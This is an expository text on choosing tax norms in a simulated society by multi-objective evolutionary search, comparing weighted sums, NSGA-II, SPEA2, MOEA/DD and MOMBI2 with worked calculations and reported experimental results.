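Ordered from highest to lowest equality, the four regimes score 0.95, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.60 on equality, and -0.28, 0.74, 0.88 and 0.93 on fairness. Fairness rises each time equality falls, so none of the four dominates another. Searches that each maximised a single number have therefore already traced a rough front. Moving from the fairness regime to the product regime raises equality by 0.11 and lowers fairness by 0.05. Gaining the next 0.03 of equality lowers fairness by 0.14, and gaining the last 0.21 lowers it by 1.02.

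Montes and Sierra did not use a weighted sum, which is probably the most familiar way to combine objectives, but their four points show how it would behave. With a weight $w$ on equality, the score is

$$S=w\cdot\text{equality}+(1-w)\cdot\text{fairness}.$$

Equal weights give 0.335 to the equality regime, 0.74 to the maximin regime, 0.765 to the fairness regime and 0.795 to the product regime, which wins. To find where the winner changes, set two totals equal. The maximin regime always totals 0.74, because its two scores are the same. It draws level with the product regime when

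$$0.71w+0.88(1-w)=0.74,\qquad w=\frac{0.14}{0.17}\approx 0.824,$$

and the equality regime draws level with it when

$$0.95w-0.28(1-w)=0.74,\qquad w=\frac{1.02}{1.23}\approx 0.829.$$

The same calculation puts the switch from the fairness regime to the product regime at about 0.31.

| Weight on equality | Regime with the highest total |
|---|---|
| Below 0.31 | Fairness |
| 0.31 to 0.824 | Product |
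| 0.824 to 0.829 | Maximin |
| Above 0.829 | Equality |

These thresholds are based on scores rounded to two decimals, and the maximin regime's range is so narrow that rounding or sampling error could eliminate it.

The weights are a poor guide to the outcomes they produce. Raising the weight on equality from 0.32 to 0.82 changes nothing, but raising it further to 0.83 replaces a regime that keeps most evaders in the poorest group with one that makes most of them the richest people in the society. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) makes the general point that weights are hard to interpret because what they select depends on the scales, the units and the shape of the trade-off. A committee that agreed on "about 80% equality" would have little idea what it had chosen until it saw the resulting societies.

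### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

Each available norm set can be plotted as a dot on a chart with equality on the horizontal axis and fairness on the vertical axis. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line that falls from left to right, with a slope set by the weights. The norm set with the highest sum is the first dot this line touches as it slides in from beyond the upper right corner without tilting. If the outer edge of the cloud of dots bulges outward everywhere, each dot on the edge is the first one touched at some slope. If the edge bends inward between two dots, the line reaches one of those two before any dot in the hollow, whatever its slope.

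Three invented norm sets illustrate this. A scores 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on fairness, B scores 0.1 and 0.9, and C scores 0.45 on both. Neither A nor B dominates C. With any weights that sum to 1, the weighted totals of A and B average 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.5 or higher, while C's total is always 0.45. A weighted-sum search therefore never chooses C, even though C is the only balanced option and both a product and a maximin search would choose it.

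The maximin regime in the tax society is close to this position. On the straight line between the product and equality regimes, an equality score of 0.74 corresponds to a fairness score of 0.735. The maximin regime has the same equality score and a fairness score of 0.74, so it lies only 0.005 outside the line. If its true fairness score were 0.73, it would be in a hollow, and no weights would select it from these four regimes.

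*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) states that the best solution for a weighted sum is always undominated if every weight is positive. The converse, that every undominated solution is best for some set of weights, is guaranteed only if the front has no hollows. If the front bends inward along its whole length, weighted sums find only the two extremes (*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, 2024). In the tax society, these would be the regimes that most neglect one of the values.

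Hollows occur in practical design problems. De Weer and colleagues computed fronts for the design of load-bearing structures and found that they often consisted of pieces from separate families of designs, with dents and gaps where the pieces met. The tax front might have similar dents and gaps, since the equality regime works by averaging wealth and the other three regimes trap evaders at the bottom, but four points are too few to tell.

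A score with a different shape can help with a hollow, where trying more weights does not. One option is the Chebyshev score, which is a candidate's largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. Maximin is the special case with equal weights and an ideal of 1 on every value, so repeating the maximin search with unequal weights could reach other parts of the tax front, including any hollows. Another option is to maximise equality subject to a minimum for fairness. With a minimum of 0.8, the product regime would be the best of the four. De Weer and colleagues note that this method can reach every undominated solution, but that no solution qualifies if the minimum is set too high.

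A learning algorithm may miss solutions that a score can reach in theory. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) trained a simulated submarine to trade the value of a treasure against the time needed to fetch it, on a front that bends inward. They tried eleven pairs of weights with both a weighted sum and a Chebyshev score, and tested both scores on a second task with three objectives. Success depended heavily on the task and the shape of the front, and both scores often lost good solutions found earlier in training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that curved scores, including one based on a product, made results worse in PPO, a popular gradient-based learning method. The problem with curved scores in PPO should not affect Montes and Sierra's algorithm, because its tournaments use only the order of the scores.

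### When one score is enough

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to weighted sums because they assume that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another, which it calls the "scalar fallacy". The paper argues that some priorities should not be traded away in high-stakes cases. This is a good argument against weighted sums as a universal method, but it is weaker against combined scores in general. Maximin does not let a gain in one value offset a fall in the lowest score, and a designer can add a hard minimum to the search.

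If the people concerned accept a weighted sum, the hollows in the front don't matter either. Whatever weights they agree on, a norm set that no weights would select scores worse than some alternative. The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes cases where the user's way of weighing the objectives is known in advance from cases where it is uncertain or where the user could never write it down. When it is known, combining the objectives before the search is reasonable, and computing a whole front would mostly produce options nobody will pick.

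Using a single score also takes less computation, because it needs only one search and can allow faster methods. In *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017) choose norms from a fixed list by how many other norms each one represents, what it costs and which moral values it supports. They write these problems as linear programs, which need no evolutionary search. Solving a weighted sum repeatedly with different weights is also usually an efficient way to get a rough front, according to *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization* (2019).

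The formula also makes the value judgement visible. Anyone can object that Montes and Sierra's product demands too much balance, or ask who chose a weight of 0.8. However, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that, in practice, engineers adjust the formula until the behaviour looks acceptable. The engineers have to guess both what the real decision makers want and what each adjustment will do, and they may stop at an acceptable result when a much better one is available. In one of the guide's examples, a controller for a vehicle clutch had to engage it both quickly and smoothly. The first study merged the two aims into one reward and got acceptable results, and a later study that compared several ways of combining them found better controllers.

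The tax example supports them on this point. People can inspect the judgement in a weight of 0.82 but not its consequences, which change completely at 0.83. A front shows the consequences before anyone has to commit to a weight. People who change their minds can move to another point on the front without a new search, and they can see at each point how much of one value they would lose by gaining a little more of another. In the tax society, the four searches leave this trade-off unknown for equality scores between 0.74 and 0.95, so a norm set with a score of 0.85 might keep most of the maximin regime's fairness or lose nearly all of it.

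## How an evolutionary algorithm builds the Pareto front

More single-score searches, each with different weights or a different minimum, could fill the gap between equality scores of 0.74 and 0.95. A multi-objective evolutionary algorithm (MOEA) is designed to fill it in one run by keeping its population of norm sets spread across the whole range of trade-offs.

When Riad and colleagues set up the tax society for this kind of search, they treated the norm parameters as decision variables, the numbers that the algorithm may change, and the values as objectives. A candidate is then a list of twelve numbers. Montes and Sierra's equality regime, for example, would be

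$$(0.20, 0.29, 0.26, 0.35, 0.27 \mid 0.20, 0.22, 0.19, 0.26, 0.13 \mid 0.44 \mid 0.61),$$

with five tax rates, five shares of the common fund, the detection chance and the fine. Evaluating the list takes a batch of simulated histories and gives a pair of scores, here (0.95, -0.28). Each history yields a score on every value, so adding a value does not add simulations for a given candidate.

Riad and colleagues tried the algorithms NSGA-II, SPEA2, MOEA/DD and MOMBI2, which differ mainly in how they decide which candidates survive. NSGA-II, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002, is the most widely used MOEA and the easiest to follow by hand.

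### One round of NSGA-II

In each generation, $N$ parents produce $N$ offspring. NSGA-II merges the two groups and cuts the pool back to $N$, so a good parent stays in the population until better solutions replace it. Suppose $N$ is 3 and the pool contains the four regimes from Montes and Sierra's single-score searches, their society without taxes, and an invented norm set that scores 0.50 on equality and 0.40 on fairness.

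| Norm set | Equality | Fairness | Layer | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality regime | 0.95 | -0.28 | 1 | infinite |
| Maximin regime | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1 | 1.64 |
| Product regime | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Fairness regime | 0.60 | 0.93 | 1 | infinite |
| Invented norm set | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2 | not needed |
| No taxes | 0.34 | -0.59 | 3 | not needed |

The algorithm first sorts the pool into layers. Layer 1 contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. The algorithm then sets those aside and puts every candidate that no other remaining candidate dominates into layer 2, and so on. The maximin, product and fairness regimes all dominate the invented norm set, which dominates the society without taxes.

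The layers fill the available places in order. Here layer 1 has four members for three places, so one of them must go, and dominance cannot decide which. NSGA-II decides by crowding distance, which measures how much empty space surrounds a candidate. It sorts the layer on each objective separately, takes the gap between the candidate's two neighbours, divides it by the layer's full range on that objective, and adds up the results. On equality, the product regime's neighbours are the maximin and fairness regimes, and the same two are its neighbours on fairness:

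$$\frac{0.74-0.60}{0.95-0.60}+\frac{0.93-0.74}{0.93-(-0.28)}=0.40+0.16=0.56.$$

The maximin regime's neighbours are the equality and product regimes:

$$\frac{0.95-0.71}{0.35}+\frac{0.88-(-0.28)}{1.21}=0.69+0.96=1.64.$$

The candidates with the highest and lowest scores on each objective get an infinite distance, so the algorithm keeps them. It removes the product regime, which has the smallest distance.

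Few people would choose to discard this regime, which has the highest weighted total of the four for every weight on equality between 0.31 and 0.824. The algorithm discards it because it has close neighbours, which has no bearing on how good a tax system it is. In a population of 100 this rarely matters, since the neighbours offer nearly the same trade-off. In a small population the loss can matter, and a designer can guard against it by keeping an archive of every undominated norm set the search finds.

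Each gap is a fraction of the range, so shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change the crowding distances. The alternative fairness formula, which sets zero at the level expected by chance, would therefore have led to the same choice.

The original NSGA-II calculates the distances once and then removes all the surplus candidates. If a layer is evenly spaced, all its inner members are tied, so the algorithm might delete several in a row and leave a gap. *Why Popular MOEAs Are Popular* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version that removes one candidate at a time and updates its neighbours' distances after each removal. With two objectives, each removal affects at most four other candidates, so the update takes little computation.

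### Breeding the next generation

NSGA-II chooses each parent by a binary tournament. It draws two candidates at random and takes the one in the better layer or, if they are in the same layer, the one with the larger crowding distance. Among the three survivors in the example, the equality and fairness regimes would both beat the maximin regime. Breeding therefore favours the ends of the front and stretches with few candidates.

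Riad and colleagues combined parents by simulated binary crossover. For parents with the values $a$ and $b$ on some parameter, the two children get

$$\frac{a+b}{2}\pm\beta\,\frac{b-a}{2},\qquad
\beta=\begin{cases}(2u)^{1/(\eta+1)} & \text{if } u\le 0.5\\ \left(\dfrac{1}{2(1-u)}\right)^{1/(\eta+1)} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. When $\beta$ is 1, the children have their parents' values. A larger $\eta$ keeps $\beta$ closer to 1, and Riad and colleagues set $\eta$ to 20. Parents with tax rates of 20% and 40% then have children within 1.2 percentage points of one parent's rate about nine times in ten. Montes and Sierra's crossover would spread the children evenly between 15% and 45%. Since simulated binary crossover stays so close to the parents, most of the variety it produces comes from new combinations, such as one parent's tax rates with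 the other's fine.

Larger changes come from polynomial mutation, which adds a random step to a parameter. The step is a fraction of the permitted range:

$$\delta=\begin{cases}(2u)^{1/(\eta+1)}-1 & \text{if } u<0.5\\ 1-\big(2(1-u)\big)^{1/(\eta+1)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\eta$ at 20 again, half the steps are smaller than about 3% of the range, and one in ten is larger than about 10%. Each parameter mutates with a probability of one in twelve, so a child has one mutation on average, and about 35% of children have none.

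### Three other ways of ranking

*Semantic-based Distance Approaches in Multi-objective Genetic Programming* (2020) defines two counts that SPEA2 uses. The first, a candidate's strength, is how many others it dominates, and the second is how many dominate it. A candidate's penalty is the total strength of everything that dominates it, so an undominated candidate has a penalty of 0. In the example, the invented norm set has a penalty of 6 and the society without taxes has a penalty of 8.

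If there are too many undominated candidates, SPEA2 removes the one closest to its nearest neighbour, breaking ties by the distance to the second-nearest neighbour, then the third, and so on. SPEA2 would also drop the product regime. According to *Proven Approximation Guarantees in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025), a simple version of SPEA2 can spread its candidates optimally on OneMinMax, a test problem that counts the zeros and the ones in a string as separate scores. The best proven guarantee for a comparable NSGA-II is about a factor of two worse.

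MOEA/DD selects candidates using both dominance and a fixed set of directions. Each direction is a ratio of losses, measured from the best known score on each value, and the algorithm assigns each candidate to the nearest direction. It normally discards a candidate from a poor dominance layer and a crowded direction, but it may keep a dominated candidate that is alone in its direction.

If the tax example had only three directions, one would allow losses only in equality, one only in fairness, and one equally in both. The maximin regime has lost 0.60 of the range in equality and 0.16 in fairness, and the product regime has lost 0.69 and 0.04, so both are closest to the first direction, which is also the fairness regime's. The society without taxes is the only candidate in the even direction, so MOEA/DD might keep it even though every other candidate dominates it. A new norm set scoring about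 0.81 on equality and 0.45 on fairness would also belong to the even direction and dominate the society without taxes, so it would probably replace it. The new norm set would also lie in the gap that the single-score searches left.

MOMBI2 ranks all candidates separately for each direction, without using layers. The rankings use a score like the Chebyshev score, which depends on the largest weighted shortfall, and each candidate keeps its best rank. With the same three directions, the equality, fairness and maximin regimes would each come first in one ranking, and the product regime would never do better than second. An extra direction that allowed nine times as much loss in equality as in fairness would put the product regime first. The choice of directions therefore determines which compromises the search protects, although a designer may think of it as a technical setting.

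### Why dominance weakens as values are added

A norm set that is worse than another on four values is not dominated if it is slightly better on a fifth. If scores on $m$ values are independent, one random candidate beats another on all of them with probability $(1/2)^m$, so the chance that one of the two dominates the other is $2^{1-m}$. This is a half for two values and a sixteenth for five.

The expected number of undominated candidates in a random population follows from a short argument. Rank $n$ candidates from best to worst on the first value. Only the $k-1$ candidates above the one in place $k$ can dominate it, and one of them does so if it also wins on all the other values. The candidate in place $k$ is therefore undominated exactly when it is undominated among the top $k$ on the remaining $m-1$ values. Adding up these chances gives

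$$E(n,m)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{E(k,m-1)}{k},\qquad E(k,1)=1.$$

For 100 candidates, the results are:

| Number of values | Chance that neither of two candidates dominates the other | Expected undominated candidates out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 75% | 14.3 |
| 5 | 94% | 43.9 |

These figures describe a random starting population. Selection then fills the population with undominated candidates, and once layer 1 has more members than there are places, survival depends only on crowding distance. From then on, selection rewards progress towards the true front only when a new candidate happens to dominate an existing one.

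Human values aren't independent. A value adds few undominated candidates if it nearly coincides with one already included, and more if it conflicts with it. *Many-Objective Problems Are Not Always Difficult for Pareto Dominance-Based Evolutionary Algorithms*, by Ishibuchi, Matsumoto and colleagues, tested NSGA-II on 18 types of problem with differently shaped fronts and feasible regions. The aim was to check whether earlier reports that its performance declines with many objectives hold in general. As the title indicates, having many objectives does not always make a problem difficult for such algorithms.

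Crowding distance has its own weakness with more than two objectives, which *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* (2025) attributes to sorting each objective separately. With two objectives, neighbours on one list are also neighbours on the other, because fairness rises as equality falls along the front. With three, two norm sets might have almost the same equality score but differ widely on the other objectives. The rule still counts them as neighbours, so a candidate can seem crowded when nothing is near it. *Speeding Up the NSGA-II With a Simple Tie-Breaking Rule* (2024) cites a proof that NSGA-II needs at least exponential time to find the whole front of OneMinMax with three or more objectives, unless the population is much larger than the front. *Hot off the Press* (2025) reports that a different way of breaking ties removes the difficulty on this benchmark and two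 others, so the dominance-based layers cannot be the only cause.

Reference directions help because they do not depend on neighbours in a sorted list. Like its predecessor NSGA-II, NSGA-III merges parents with offspring and sorts them into layers (*On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization*, 2026), but it fills the last places using directions. It repeatedly picks the direction with the fewest survivors and adds a candidate from it. This makes the survivors spread over the whole range of trade-offs, even when no candidate dominates any other. *The First Theoretical Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III* (2025) reports experiments on OneMinMax in which NSGA-III always reached the best possible spread when it had as many directions as places. With more directions than places, the spread got worse, and the algorithm could lose the extremes.

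The number of directions grows quickly with the number of values. A standard grid in steps of one sixth has

$$\binom{6+5-1}{5-1}=210$$

directions for five values, which is also the size of the population that Riad and colleagues used for their five-value problem. Only five of these 210 directions allow some loss on every value. The other 205 aim for the best known score on at least one of them. A designer who expects the acceptable compromise to require a little from everybody would need a finer grid or extra directions in the middle. In Riad and colleagues' tests, the two algorithms that use directions came out ahead with five values but not with two.

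### Lucky scores and the cost of avoiding them

NSGA-II compares estimated scores as if they were exact. For example, 100 norm sets might all give each of the ten evaders an even chance of ending in the poorest group, so every norm set's true fairness score is 0. If each norm set is scored on a single history, and the evaders' outcomes are independent, it gets 0.8 or more when at least nine evaders end up in that group. The probability of this is 11 in 1,024 for one norm set, but the odds are about two to one that at least one of the 100 scores that high by luck. Averaging over 500 histories would reduce the highest of the 100 scores to roughly 0.04.

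A lucky score persists when parents are merged with offspring, because a parent normally keeps its old score. Crowding distance makes this worse. A norm set with a lucky score often has the highest score on some value, which gives it an infinite distance and protects it until another candidate matches or beats that score. Riad and colleagues ran their Monte Carlo sampling only after the search had finished, so the scores that decided survival were presumably much noisier than Montes and Sierra's. Sampling afterwards can correct the scores of the final norm sets but can't recover good ones that the search discarded.

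One remedy is to score the parents again. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) evolve ways of blending language models, and score parents and offspring together on a fresh sample of prompts in every generation. They prove that if the samples are independent and the scores bounded, a clearly inferior candidate survives by luck for $T$ generations with probability at most $\rho^T$, for some $\rho$ below 1. Rescoring the parents doubles the number of evaluations, because they make up half of the pool and would otherwise keep their old scores.

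*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reduces noise with less computation. It evolves small add-on modules for a language model and gives every module in a generation the same prompts, so none gets an easier test. The equivalent in the tax society would be to start every norm set from the same distributions of wealth and use the same random numbers to determine which evaders are caught. This makes comparisons fairer, but a norm set could still do well only on the histories in that sample.

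Accurate estimates require many histories. Reducing the worst-case standard error from 0.045 to 0.01 would take 10,000 histories for each norm set, 20 times as many as Montes and Sierra used. Riad and colleagues' five-value search had 210 candidates and 500 generations, or about 105,000 evaluations. Even at 500 histories per evaluation, it would require more than 52 million histories. This is feasible for a tax formula, but not for a society of language models, where a single history can require many model calls. Guo and colleagues' search, with 32 modules, 256 prompts and 50 generations, already requires some 410,000 generated responses.

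A designer can reduce the number of simulations by running a few for every candidate and more only when candidates score similarly. Another option is a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the simulation's results. In an abstract for GECCO (2025), a conference on evolutionary computation, Leshan Tan and colleagues report that a surrogate cut training time by about 76% in a truck-scheduling problem, with comparable results. But a surrogate's errors can be systematic. If it overrates high fines, for instance, the search will move towards high fines, and running the search for longer won't correct the mistake.

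### Norm sets that break the constraints

The five shares of the common fund must add up to 100%, but ordinary crossover and mutation don't guarantee this. A child might take its first two shares from the equality regime (20% and 22%) and the other three from the fairness regime (42%, 24% and 9%). The total is 117%, so the government would distribute more money than the fund contains.

A repair step divides each share by the total, which turns these five into about 17%, 19%, 36%, 21% and 8%. This is quick and always produces a valid norm set, but it changes the effect of a mutation, since raising one share now lowers the other four. Kong and colleagues instead build the constraint into the encoding by passing unrestricted numbers through a function whose outputs always sum to 1 and can be exactly 0, so every candidate is valid.

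A penalty leaves the child unchanged but lowers its scores according to the size of the violation. The designer must decide how much to lower them for a given violation. If the penalty is too small, the algorithm may select norm sets that hand out nonexistent money, and if it is too large, the search may avoid good norm sets close to the limit.

Constrained dominance, which Deb and colleagues introduced with NSGA-II, needs no such number. A valid candidate beats an invalid one, the candidate with the smaller violation wins if both are invalid, and ordinary dominance applies if both are valid. This works well for limits that many candidates satisfy by chance, such as a minimum fairness score of 0.5. Under that limit, the equality regime would lose to any norm set that met the minimum. The method is a poor fit for the shares because five random numbers almost never add up to exactly 1, so nearly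 every candidate would start out invalid.

Riad and colleagues state the constraint on the shares but describe no way of enforcing it, and their published norm sets violate it. In the set that scores 0.80 on fairness and 0.86 on equality, the shares are 52.75%, 69.74%, 47.87%, 51.03% and 54.30%, which total 276%. The simulation may have rescaled them, in which case the effective shares were about 19%, 25%, 17%, 19% and 20%. But rescaling could not explain the detection chance of 91.72%, which exceeds their own limit of 50%. This limit applies to a single number rather than a sum, so the algorithm could have enforced it by never generating a value above 50%.

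### What theory says about using dominance alone

Practical MOEAs all combine dominance with another criterion, such as crowding distance, distances to other candidates or reference directions. Runtime analysis, which uses mathematical proof to estimate how many evaluations an algorithm needs, offers some evidence that these additions are essential. Researchers usually compare these MOEAs with GSEMO, a simple algorithm that mutates a randomly chosen candidate, keeps the result unless an existing candidate dominates it, and deletes everything the new candidate dominates. GSEMO has no population limit and no rule for spreading candidates out.

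Duc-Cuong Dang, Andre Opris and Dirk Sudholt obtained the most general result in *Why Dominance Is Not Enough* (2025). As Li and colleagues summarise it, they constructed a problem in which almost no candidate dominates any other and only two points lie on the front. They proved that any algorithm that selects by dominance alone and treats zeros and ones alike when it varies candidates takes exponential time with high probability. NSGA-II, NSGA-III and SMS-EMOA, which favours the candidates that add most to the area the front dominates, need only quadratic time on average. For a 100-bit string, the difference is roughly that between $100^2$, or 10,000, and $2^{100}$, a 31-digit number. When almost nothing dominates anything else, dominance gives a search little direction, but crowding distance still distinguishes candidates at the edges from those in the middle.

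Dang and colleagues showed that GSEMO fails badly under a drastic form of noise, while NSGA-II can still find the whole front of one noisy benchmark. A plausible reason is that when noise makes a new candidate look better than it is, GSEMO deletes every candidate it appears to dominate. NSGA-II has a fixed population size and keeps dominated candidates when there is room. In *Illustrating the Efficiency of Popular Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms Using Runtime Analysis* (2024), they also designed a function on which GSEMO is extremely slow but NSGA-II, NSGA-III and SMS-EMOA are fast, as long as these three avoid duplicate candidates.

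Li and colleagues object that these results concern newly designed problems, sometimes with modified algorithms, and measure the time needed to find the complete front. The advantage can disappear on more familiar problems. In *Running Time Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)*, Bian and Qian (2022) proved the same running-time bounds for NSGA-II on three standard two-objective benchmarks as earlier work had proved for GSEMO and an even simpler algorithm.

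Their own paper uses an established benchmark with an enormous front, and the task requires only an approximation of it. This is closer to the tax problem, where the parameters vary continuously. For a string of $n$ bits, NSGA-II with updated crowding distances, NSGA-III, SMS-EMOA and SPEA2 all need on the order of $n^2\log n$ evaluations or fewer, while GSEMO needs at least about $2^{n^{1/4}}$, up to a constant in the exponent. But if all the hidden constants were 1, GSEMO's lower bound would exceed $n^2\log n$ only when $n$ reached several million, and a norm set with twelve parameters of 30 bits each has only 360 bits. GSEMO may be far slower than its lower bound, but the proof does not establish that it would be slow on a problem of that size.

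Crossover has similar support. *Many Objective Problems Where Crossover is Provably Essential* (2024) constructs problems on which both NSGA-III and GSEMO find the whole Pareto front in polynomial time with crossover, but take exponential time to find even one point on it without crossover. A rule for spreading solutions out therefore does not always make up for a lack of crossover.

Rules that spread solutions out have some experimental support outside these constructed problems. When Guo and colleagues removed crowding distance from their algorithm, the share of 50 prompt groups it handled adequately fell from 82.5% to 70.0%. Removing its archive, which also preserves variety, had nearly the same effect. Neither this experiment nor the proofs involve norms. The tax society has twelve continuous parameters and noisy scores, and nobody has proved how long any of these algorithms would take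 to approximate its front.

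## The tax experiments with two and five values

Riad and colleagues tested NSGA-II, SPEA2, MOEA/DD and MOMBI2 on an adapted version of the tax society. They published their model, NOVA (Norms Optimisation and Value Alignment), in October 2023. An earlier version, NAO, from May 2023, reports the same scores for the algorithms. It lacks the vote that NOVA uses to pick a norm set, but gives more detail on how the values trade off.

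### Who holds which value

In both versions the regulating agent is the government. Each value belongs either to the government or to one of the five wealth groups:

| Holder | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Equality | 1 minus twice the Gini index |
| Group 1 (poorest) | Low tax on group 1 | 1 minus group 1's tax rate |
| Group 2 | None | |
| Group 3 | Fairness | Twice the proportion of evaders in group 1, minus 1 |
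| Group 4 | Gains for group 4 | Group 4's gain in a round, divided by the common fund |
| Group 5 (richest) | Wealth for group 5 | Group 5's share of all wealth |

The two-value experiment uses only equality and fairness, with the same formulas as Montes and Sierra. The five-value experiment adds three scores that measure interests more than values, since each rises when one group gets better terms, but an MOEA handles all five in the same way.

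Group 1's score is based directly on a tax rate in the norm set, not on an outcome. Montes and Sierra's fairness regime would therefore score 0.99, even though it traps the group's members in poverty.

Riad and colleagues left group 2 without a value to see how other people's values affect citizens who have none of their own, but they do not report how the group fared. Only the equality score offers group 2 any general protection. A norm set that moved money from group 2 to group 4 might reduce equality somewhat, but it would raise the score for group 4's value, so it could stay on the Pareto front.

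The values also belong to groups rather than individual citizens. A citizen who falls from group 5 to group 1 stops caring about the wealth of the top fifth and starts caring about taxes on the bottom fifth. The norms therefore affect who holds each value. Real people's politics may well shift with their income, but in the model the shift is automatic and complete.

### Two measures of a front

An MOEA returns a set of points, so comparing two algorithms requires a metric that scores the whole set. Riad and colleagues used two such metrics.

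Hypervolume is the size of the region that a front dominates, measured from a fixed bad reference point. With two values it is an area. If the undominated points run from the highest equality score to the lowest, with equality scores $e_i$ and fairness scores $f_i$, and the reference point is $(r_e,r_f)$, then

$$HV=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-r_e)(f_i-f_{i-1}),\qquad f_0=r_f.$$

Each term is the area of a horizontal strip. For the four regimes that Montes and Sierra found, measured from the worst possible scores of -1 and -1, the strips are

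$$1.95\times0.72+1.74\times1.02+1.71\times0.14+1.60\times0.05\approx3.50.$$

The largest possible area is 4, which would require a norm set with a perfect score on both values. Adding a point to a front increases the area if no existing point dominates it, and otherwise leaves the area unchanged. A front that covers everything another front covers, and more, therefore has the larger hypervolume. However, a front with a larger hypervolume can still miss a trade-off that the other contains.

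The reference point affects how much each norm set contributes to the area. Measured from (-1, -1), dropping the equality regime would remove 0.151 of the area, while dropping the product regime would remove only 0.015. Measured from (0, 0), the total area is about 0.68 out of 1, and the equality regime adds nothing to it because its fairness score is below zero. A designer who considers negative scores unacceptable has a reason to prefer (0, 0).

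IGD+ measures how far a front $A$ falls short of a reference front $Z$:

$$\mathrm{IGD}^{+}(A)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\ \min_{a\in A}\sqrt{\sum_i \max(z_i-a_i,\,0)^2}.$$

For each point on the reference front, the formula finds the candidate with the smallest shortfall, ignoring any value on which the candidate does better. It then averages these shortfalls. Suppose the four regimes are the reference front and an algorithm has found only the product regime. That regime falls 0.24 short of the equality regime in equality, 0.03 short of the maximin regime in equality and 0.05 short of the fairness regime in fairness. Its shortfall from itself is zero, so the average is 0.08. An algorithm that had found only the equality regime would score 0.85, because that regime's fairness is more than a point lower than any other regime's.

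Rescaling one value multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor, so the algorithms keep the same hypervolume ranking, provided the reference point is rescaled too. Rescaling can change the IGD+ ranking, because IGD+ combines shortfalls on different values into one distance.

### Thirty runs of four algorithms

The society had 200 citizens. The number of evaders varied at random, whereas Montes and Sierra always used ten. Each algorithm ran 30 times on each problem, for 500 generations per run. The population held up to 100 norm sets in the two-value problem and 210 in the five-value problem.

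For each problem, Riad and colleagues pooled the results of all the algorithms. They took the reference point for hypervolume from the worst scores in the pool and the reference front for IGD+ from the undominated points. They then compared the best algorithm with each of the others using a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks the individual runs and so does not assume the scores follow a bell curve. They called two algorithms tied if the p-value was above 0.01.

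The table gives means over the 30 runs, with the standard deviation of the hypervolume in brackets.

| Algorithm | Hypervolume, two values | IGD+, two values | Hypervolume, five values | IGD+, five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.904 (0.085) | 0.056 | 0.322 (0.015) | 0.109 |
| SPEA2 | 0.863 (0.181) | 0.097 | 0.343 (0.010) | 0.076 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.860 (0.090) | 0.103 | 0.386 (0.009) | 0.039 |
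| MOMBI2 | 0.031 (0.090) | 1.243 | 0.378 (0.023) | 0.086 |

The hypervolumes appear to be fractions of the region between the worst and best scores found. A single norm set that gets 80% of the way from worst to best on every value covers $0.8^2$, or 64%, of the region with two values, but only $0.8^5$, or 33%, with five. The fall in hypervolume from about 0.9 to below 0.4 therefore does not mean that the searches did less than half as well with five values.

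With two values, NSGA-II had the best averages, but SPEA2 and MOEA/DD tied with it on hypervolume. Of these three, SPEA2 varied most between runs. MOMBI2 failed almost completely. Other algorithms' solutions dominated most of its solutions, and even its best run reached only 0.43.

With five values, MOEA/DD and MOMBI2 tie on hypervolume, and MOEA/DD is significantly better than all the other algorithms on IGD+. MOEA/DD's hypervolume is 0.064 higher than NSGA-II's, a difference more than four times the standard deviation of either algorithm and therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

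Plots of single runs help explain why MOMBI2 does well on hypervolume but less well on IGD+. Its five-value solutions lay close to the best ones found but covered a narrower range. A gap in a front adds to IGD+ at every reference point inside the gap, whereas a few strong points can still dominate a large volume. NSGA-II's solutions gathered at the extremes, while MOEA/DD's included the extremes and the space between them. When Riad and colleagues plotted equality, fairness and group 5's wealth together, the front looked roughly straight and broken into pieces. A weighted-sum search would do badly on such a front because it tends to return one of the ends of a straight stretch.

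Both measures compare the algorithms only with one another. If all four missed the same region of good norm sets, the pooled results would not show it. Riad and colleagues also did not run a random search, or a series of single-score searches with different weights, under the same conditions. The experiment therefore ranks four MOEAs but does not show whether a designer needs one.

### Why the ranking reverses

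NSGA-II ranks first with two values but last with five. The most likely reason is that few norm sets dominate each other on five values, so selection depends mostly on crowding distance. Crowding distance always favors solutions at the extremes, which is where NSGA-II's solutions clustered.

SPEA2's results suggest that crowding distance is a large part of NSGA-II's problem. Like NSGA-II, SPEA2 relies on dominance and uses no reference directions, but it measures how far apart candidates are on all the values together. With five values, it beats NSGA-II on both measures and comes second on IGD+, ahead of MOMBI2.

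MOEA/DD, which combines dominance with reference directions, is in the leading group on hypervolume in both experiments. This would be expected if dominance helps most with few values and directions help most with many. MOMBI2 has directions but no dominance layers, which might explain part of its failure with two values. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since ranking candidates by their largest weighted shortfall ought to work with two values. An unsuitable setting or a bug may also be responsible. Riad and colleagues note that MOMBI2 found dominated solutions but do not say why.

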